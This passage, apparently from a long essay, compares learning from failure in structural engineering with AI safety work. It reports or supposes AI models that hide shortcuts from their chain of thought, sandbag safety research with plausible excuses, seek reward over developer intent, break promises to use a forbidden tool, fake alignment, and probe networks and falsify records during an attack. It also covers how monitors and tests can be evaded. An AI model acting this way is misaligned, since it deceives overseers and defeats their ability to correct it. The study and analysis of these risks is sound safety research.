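Deliberate deception would make learning harder still. *AGI Ruin* considers an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. Someone with no other information about when problems appear might guess that this one comes in the middle, in which case about half of the problems would first appear after AI systems had begun to fake good behaviour. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form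 and find solutions that still worked in more powerful systems.

Christiano replies that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, people have already lost and the later problems hardly matter. If they solve it, they can observe the later problems and work on those too. An AI may also start deceiving people before it is good at it, which would give researchers some early examples. This is a good answer to the worry about how many problems come later, but it requires researchers to know whether they have solved deception. A model that has only become better at deceiving could pass the same tests as an honest one.

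### How hidden faults could mislead a developer

An invented example shows how Wentworth's problem could affect an AI developer. Suppose a model sometimes takes shortcuts, such as passing a coding test without solving the task, and usually mentions them in its chain of thought. The developer then penalises every mention of a shortcut. Before the penalty, the model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards, it takes 80 and mentions 30. Mentions fall by two thirds, but shortcuts fall by only a fifth, and unmentioned shortcuts rise from 10 to 50.

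A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would greatly overestimate how well the penalty was working. To find the others, the developer would need a way to recognise shortcuts without relying on the model's own account. Yudkowsky warned in *AGI Ruin* that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. The model in the example need not be planning to deceive anyone, since training has discouraged it from mentioning shortcuts.

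A developer who noticed the problem could stop penalising what the model writes in its reasoning. Structural engineers draw this kind of lesson from a near miss, and other developers could adopt the rule without repeating the mistake. But the rule only preserves a source of evidence and does not guarantee that the reasoning is complete, since the model in the example did not mention a tenth of its shortcuts even before the penalty.

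In a second invented example, a developer uses a model for research, and the model puts less effort into safety research than into anything else. It gives plausible excuses for its failures, so people who read its reports notice nothing. The developer could detect the difference by giving the model pairs of equally difficult tasks and describing one task in each pair as safety research and the other as ordinary research. If the model solved 60 percent of the ordinary tasks but only 40 percent of the safety tasks, the description alone would seem to be affecting its work.

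Such a gap would not show that the model was trying to gain power. It might object to some of the work on ethical grounds, but then it would be better to refuse openly. The secrecy would still be a problem, because researchers may abandon a method they think failed on its merits when the model had not tried hard enough.

Christiano hopes that AI will speed up alignment research, but a model that secretly does worse on safety tasks would slow down the work meant to make its successors safe, and researchers might not know why. He also argued in 2022 that AI systems are unlikely to hide their abilities for long, because training constantly selects for impressive work. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could hide its abilities on every task, but it is less reassuring about a narrow kind of task that training seldom includes, or one where people cannot easily tell good work from bad.

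The obvious correction, training the model to avoid whatever its monitors flag, could repeat the mistake in the first example. The monitors would catch only the clumsier excuses, so training might favour the convincing ones. Comparing pairs of tasks is a better check because it measures the model's work rather than its explanation. It would still fail if the model recognised the comparison and did equally poor work on both tasks.

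Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that a problem developers have suppressed in a weaker system may return in a more intelligent one. A developer who had closed the gap between the two kinds of task would therefore have to measure it again in every new model.

Developers could catch and study both kinds of concealment while people were still fully able to respond, as Christiano expects. Investigators found entries that the agents had falsified in the records of the July attack, though they could have missed more skilful falsification. But developers cannot tell how often they catch concealment, because nobody can count the cases they missed.

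Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers of early general-purpose AI make it a top priority to have safeguards that let them correct course if they turn out to have built a misaligned model. Developers could follow this strategy without solving alignment beforehand, but they would have to notice the misalignment while they could still fix it.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction reasonably well in situations like those in its training and, through careful iteration, gradually turn it into one that accepts correction everywhere. The essay still calls it reckless to try to build a superintelligence this way. An AI that accepts correction could make many later mistakes recoverable, but developers would first have to confirm that it does so in situations unlike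 those in its training.

### What would change each side's mind

By definition, nobody can learn from a terminal failure after it happens, and a safe test cannot include a real chance of causing one. The rest of the dispute is about facts: whether AI systems will gain enough power to cause such a failure, whether they will behave differently when they have it, and whether people can find that out beforehand.

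People who doubt that lessons will transfer should become more hopeful if researchers can predict how new models will behave. Before a developer trains a more capable model, researchers could write down which faults they expect it to have and which repairs they expect to last. They would then check their predictions with methods not used in training. If the predictions held for several generations of models, including predictions about hidden behaviour, that would be good evidence of transfer. A tested theory of why the repairs worked would be more convincing, because it would give some reason to expect them to last beyond the models already tested.

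People who expect lessons from smaller failures to carry over to a decisive one should worry more if serious faults keep appearing in new models without a trace in the old ones, or if repairs keep hiding faults from the tests that revealed them. A sudden jump in ability would also count against Christiano's picture of continuous training, and the condition Narayanan attached to his own view would no longer hold if recursive self-improvement occurred.

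The view that society will have time to adapt should be judged by how much AI systems can do before people give them formal responsibility. If developers kept their most capable systems securely contained, and outside defences held against realistic attacks, Yudkowsky's first claim would look less likely for those systems. If AI systems repeatedly escaped and obtained money, computing power or access that people could not take back, slow adoption by hospitals and companies would be little reason to expect enough time to adapt.

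Good behaviour in tests is limited evidence of safety, because a model with nothing to hide and a model that hides its aims perfectly would produce the same results. Researchers can make such results more informative by training hidden faults into some models and asking a separate team to find them. If the team misses most of the planted faults, its failure to find any in a new model is little evidence that the model has none.

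## What protects structures before they fail, and whether AI has an equivalent

If AI developers cannot count on smaller failures to prepare them for a decisive one, they need protections that work before anything goes wrong. Structural engineers protect buildings in advance by calculating how a structure will behave, breaking specimens in laboratories, using statistics to set safety margins, and limiting the height of some kinds of building. If these protections explain much of why buildings stay up, the claim that codes improved mainly through failure is weaker, and it matters more whether AI has anything similar.

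### Petroski's case for failure

The engineer Henry Petroski is the best-known advocate of learning from failure, and Taleb took the example of the *Titanic* from him. In *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), Petroski treats each design as a hypothesis that the structure will stand. A collapse disproves the hypothesis, but a bridge that stands does not prove it, because the bridge may be stronger than its designers realise or may not have been through its worst storm yet. Petroski also thinks success is dangerous, because after a run of sound bridges engineers make the next one longer or lighter, and they may get no warning that they have gone too far.

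Sibly and Walker provided some evidence for this in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), which studied the failures of the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. They concluded that engineers had gradually stretched a successful type of bridge beyond their experience. An effect that the usual calculations left out hardly mattered in the early examples but became decisive in the later ones.

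At Tacoma Narrows, near Seattle, that effect was the movement of the deck in the wind. Older suspension bridges mostly had decks heavy or stiff enough to resist it. Designers then made decks steadily more slender, and the one at Tacoma was supported by girders only 8 feet deep on a main span of 2,800 feet. The deck could withstand the steady push of a much stronger wind, but a wind of about 40 miles per hour made it twist until it broke.

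The four failures came about thirty years apart, and the collapse of several steel box-girder bridges around 1970 seemed to continue the pattern. One explanation is that the engineers who develop a type of bridge know its weak points but retire before their successors extend the design too far. Five dates are too few to establish a cycle, though. Petroski thought the next failure might come around 2000, but the nearest match is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened that year but hurt nobody. Sibly and Walker also started from failures, so their study can't show how often engineers extended a design that far without a failure.

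Engineers sometimes learn only part of the lesson from a failure. Lefter recalls in *Lessons Not Learned* that a plane hit the Empire State Building in the 1940s and that fire caused most of the deaths. The designers of the World Trade Center knew this and made the towers strong enough to withstand a plane's impact. In 2001 both towers survived the impacts but collapsed after the fires.

### What calculation and experiment contributed

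Engineers understood some dangers through mathematics first. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler worked out the load at which a slender column bows sideways and gives way. For a column that can pivot at both ends, it is

load = π² × E × I / L²

Here E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the column's cross-section, and L is the column's length. Doubling the length cuts the load to a quarter. A designer can apply this formula to a column unlike any built before, whereas a rule based only on collapses would cover little beyond columns similar to the ones that fell.

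Experiments can also let engineers build well beyond their experience. Robert Stephenson, who designed the Dee bridge that fell in 1847, was working at the same time on the Britannia Bridge in Wales, where trains would run through wrought-iron tubes. The longest wrought-iron span then was about 32 feet, and he needed one of 460 feet. His colleagues William Fairbairn and Eaton Hodgkinson tested tubes of different shapes until they broke, found that the top tended to crumple before the bottom tore, and redesigned the top. They then broke, repaired and strengthened a one-sixth-scale model several times. The Britannia Bridge opened in 1850 and carried trains until a fire damaged it in 1970. It went much further beyond past experience than the Dee bridge did, but Stephenson's team had deliberately produced the relevant failures in a workshop.

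Calculation can even reveal a flaw in a finished building in time to fix it before it fails. In 1978 William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp tower in New York, checked how its bolted joints would perform in winds that struck the corners. He concluded that a severe storm could bring the tower down, and welders strengthened the joints at night. Potter uses the tower to show how failures occur when the usual protections break down.

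In many cases a failure prompted a new rule, and theory helped determine its content. According to Lefter, the 1971 San Fernando earthquake destroyed an old hospital run by the Veterans Administration, a US government agency, and killed 46 patients and staff. The agency's head told the staff it must never happen again. The agency's 1972 code was the first to base earthquake design on drift (how far a building sways) rather than on force. The agency also assessed its 160 existing hospitals, and evacuated and demolished those too weak to strengthen. The US embassy in Haiti, which followed the 1972 code, was undamaged in the 2010 earthquake.

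The word "mainly" is therefore too strong if it refers to what the codes contain. Failures often determined when codes changed and which dangers they addressed, but engineers needed mechanics and experiments to decide what to require. They also needed both to learn much from a failure. At Surfside, NIST could tell which connections had probably failed first only because it could calculate the loads on them and compare those loads with the strength of full-scale copies.

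### Putting a number on the margin

Code writers have also used statistics to decide how large a margin should be. Beams made to the same design differ slightly in strength, and the loads on them vary too. Reliability-based design takes both kinds of variation into account. Its basic measure is the reliability index, which compares the average margin with how much the margin varies:

index = (mean strength − mean load) / √(strength deviation² + load deviation²)

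The deviations are standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their average. Suppose a beam's strength has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15, and its load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, all in the same units. The index is then 50/√325, or 2.77. If strength and load are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 0.3 percent.

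Now suppose better quality control halves the variation in strength to 7.5. The average strength and the safety factor of 1.5 stay the same, but the index rises to 4 and the chance of failure falls to about 3 in 100,000. A safety factor alone is therefore a poor guide to how likely a structure is to fail.

The Eurocodes, the structural codes used across much of Europe, set a target index of 3.8 for ordinary buildings over a 50-year period, which corresponds to a failure chance of about 7 in 100,000. To reach that target with the original variation, the beam in the example would need a mean strength of about 169 instead of 150.

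In the United States, a team led by Bruce Ellingwood published load factors in 1980, the numbers by which designers multiply each expected load. The team first calculated the index for structures designed under the rules of the time. It was typically about 3 for gravity loads, 2.5 with wind included and 1.75 with earthquakes included. The team then chose factors that would give similar results more consistently. For ordinary gravity loads, a designer multiplies the structure's own weight by 1.2 and the load from people and furniture by 1.6. A column that carries 50 tonnes of building and 30 tonnes of people and furniture must be designed for 108 tonnes.

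Ellingwood's team used a method called calibration, setting the overall level of safety for buildings largely from existing practice rather than from statistics. That practice reflected past collapses but also decades of buildings that had stood without trouble. AI developers have no comparable practice to calibrate against, and a short record without disasters would be a poor substitute.

### Errors outside the calculation

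The calculated chance of failure covers ordinary variation in loads and materials, but not gross human error, such as a designer who forgets a load or a builder who puts in two bars where the drawings show four. Suppose one building in 1,000 contains an error that gives it a 10 percent chance of collapsing within 50 years. These errors would add 10 collapses per 100,000 buildings to the 7 that the Eurocode target allows, so halving the calculated chance of failure would reduce the total only from 17 to 13.5.

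Gross errors may be getting more common. In *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, published by the engineering firm Arup, Lawrence (2023) credits rigorous codes with practically eliminating collapses in most developed countries during the 20th century. But he says confidential reports and legal claims now suggest that design errors are increasing. He gives no figures, and better reporting could explain part of the rise.

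His reasons are plausible, though. Engineers are building large timber structures that many codes did not anticipate. They are also adding storeys to old buildings, where it is easy to allow for the extra weight but forget the much larger increase in wind load. Software lets them skip the simple early models that used to reveal mistakes and go straight to detailed ones that are almost impossible to check. In another of Potter's examples, the concrete base of Norway's Sleipner gas platform sank during a test in 1991 because a computer model had underestimated the shear stress in its walls by nearly half.

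Lawrence thinks formal checks are very unlikely to catch every design mistake. He puts more trust in simple designs and in teams whose members question their own work and ask others for advice. He also points out that a mistake may stay hidden until an exceptional storm or earthquake, so an engineer can repeat it in many buildings over the years. Because engineers also tend to keep the mistakes they discover confidential, Lawrence concludes that his profession is often unable to learn from them. If he is right, buildings have stayed up despite rather poor feedback, and protections other than learning from failure deserve more of the credit.

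AI developers also make gross errors. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw agents probing the internal network and decided not to stop the run. Even a perfect theory of how models behave would not have prevented that decision. Simple design is also harder in AI, because developers do not choose a model's internal workings part by part, as an engineer chooses beams.

### Breaking a model on purpose

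The closest AI equivalent of loading a slab until it breaks is an experiment that puts a model's possible aims in conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this to find out whether models act to get a high score from their grader, the automated process that rates their work during training. Ordinary tests cannot easily show this, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims only for a high score behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend.

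The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of it and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

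gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate of the style when users want it

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, minus 100 for one that always followed users, and about zero for one that ignored both. In other versions, the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose training they knew. They had trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each version favored the group it was trained to please. Engineers similarly check a measuring instrument on something they have already measured. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), also describes two models that another group had trained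 to cheat for reward. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for one and changed much less for the other, which had a weaker tendency to cheat.

They then examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

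The change seems to have been specific to the grader. When the documents about coding style set users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small throughout training, which suggests that the late version had not simply absorbed the documents better. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not how the finished product behaved, because safety training came later.

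This is an advance, but a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a concrete slab breaks at the same load whether or not anyone is measuring it. In examples selected by Højmark and colleagues, one model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. This risk is one reason the researchers planted beliefs through training instead of stating them in the instructions. They found no clear case in which a model doubted the planted beliefs, although models often failed to recall them in some settings. If developers began to penalise models that scored badly on this measure, later models might learn to recognise the test.

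The results are also limited to the tasks tested, much as the 1972 connection tests were limited to their beam sizes. Engineers can use mechanics to estimate from a test on a small beam how a large one will behave, though they have sometimes got this wrong. AI researchers do not yet have a reliable way to estimate from a broken promise in a programming test how a stronger model with more to gain would behave.

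### A theory of training

Researchers are trying to develop an AI equivalent of the protections that structures have before they fail. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) say the field lacks a principled understanding of how trained agents will behave in new environments. They studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that conspicuous features of the environment strongly affect which goals an agent carries over.

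*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) deals with an earlier step, introducing a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose a model uses a certain strategy in 10 percent of its attempts, so the odds are 1 to 9, and each round of training in which the strategy helps multiplies those odds by 4/3. After ten rounds on a single kind of task, the model will use the strategy about 66 percent of the time, whether it is a trick that works only on that task or a general habit of pleasing the grader. If the ten rounds are instead spread over ten kinds of task, a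 trick that works on only one kind helps in only one round and rises to about 13 percent, while pleasing the grader helps in all ten and still reaches 66 percent.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. This is awkward for developers, who want varied training to make models useful for many kinds of work.

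A theory of this kind could help developers find the cause of a bad trait and change the training that produced it. Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on real training runs, so it has some empirical support. But Euler's formula gives the load at which a particular column will buckle, and an engineer can check the answer in an afternoon. Theories of training would need to predict how often a particular new model will deceive people, including in situations that nobody can safely test, and they are still a long way from doing so.

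### Loads and strengths nobody has measured

Developers would need to know an AI system's load and strength to calculate its reliability index. The load might be the pressure that instructions, attackers and opportunities to cheat put on the system, and the strength might be how much of that pressure it can take before it does something harmful. But neither has an agreed unit. Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a particular test, but they can infer little from a rate of 1 percent about how it will behave in a different situation. Engineers, by contrast, know that a beam that can hold 16 tonnes will also hold 10.

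The load on an AI system's safeguards is especially hard to estimate. Engineers have decades of wind measurements, and the wind doesn't blow harder on a building because its joints are weak. But attackers look for weak systems, and a misaligned AI might look for gaps in its own safeguards, so the load depends on the safeguards' strength and tends to be greatest where they are weakest.

The earlier example shows the effect. Strength had a mean of 150 and load a mean of 100, and the chance of failure was about 0.3 percent. Suppose instead that strength and load have a correlation of −0.5, so that weaker systems tend to face heavier loads. The formula for the margin's standard deviation gains an extra term:

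√(15² + 10² + 2 × 0.5 × 15 × 10) = √475 = 21.8

The index falls from 2.77 to 2.29, and the chance of failure roughly quadruples to about 1.1 percent, although the average strength and load are the same. Developers of an AI system know neither the averages nor the correlation.

AI developers can still add safeguards without these numbers, such as isolated test environments and separate monitors. Early builders also used generous margins before they could calculate stresses well. But builders could see how much stone they had added and usually knew that more would help, whereas a second AI monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

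### Limits on capability

The bridges Sibly and Walker studied failed when engineers extended a design too far, which suggests setting a limit in advance. Building codes do this for some structures. In most American areas of high earthquake risk, the national standard for loads caps buildings that rely only on special reinforced concrete walls at 160 feet, or 240 feet if their layout meets extra conditions. Engineers can go higher if they show by other means that the building will be safe enough, and an independent panel usually reviews their work.

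OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes something similar for AI. They want developers to agree on limits to how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

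OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives the next four words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 as it reaches each one, its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 4, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

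In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Companies measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and can greatly increase a model's abilities without affecting that measurement.

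OpenAI's own models support this objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity, which is calculated from this loss, changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He warns that perplexity is hard to compare between companies because it depends on the data and on how each model divides text into tokens. He still considers it highly useful, and thinks it would be enough at first to compare models from the same company.

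A cap on perplexity might slow AI progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable, at about half the rate of the best open-weight models (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If this held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts it would hold exactly, especially since a cap would give companies more reason to improve the other stages of training.

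That shift could also make models less safe. Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking grow during reinforcement learning, so a limit that encouraged more reinforcement learning might increase the behaviour that safeguards are supposed to prevent.

Height is a better basis for a limit than perplexity because inspectors can measure it and engineers know why it matters. If a steady wind presses evenly on a building, doubling the height quadruples the overturning effect. Nobody has a similar formula connecting perplexity to danger. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score.

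The second part of OpenAI's proposal may prove more useful. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers could check that directly by planting faults and counting how many their monitors miss. They could also repeat the tests for reward-seeking throughout training and stop if the gap grew too large. They would still have to choose the threshold, and unlike Ellingwood's team in 1980, they have no long-established practice to take it from.
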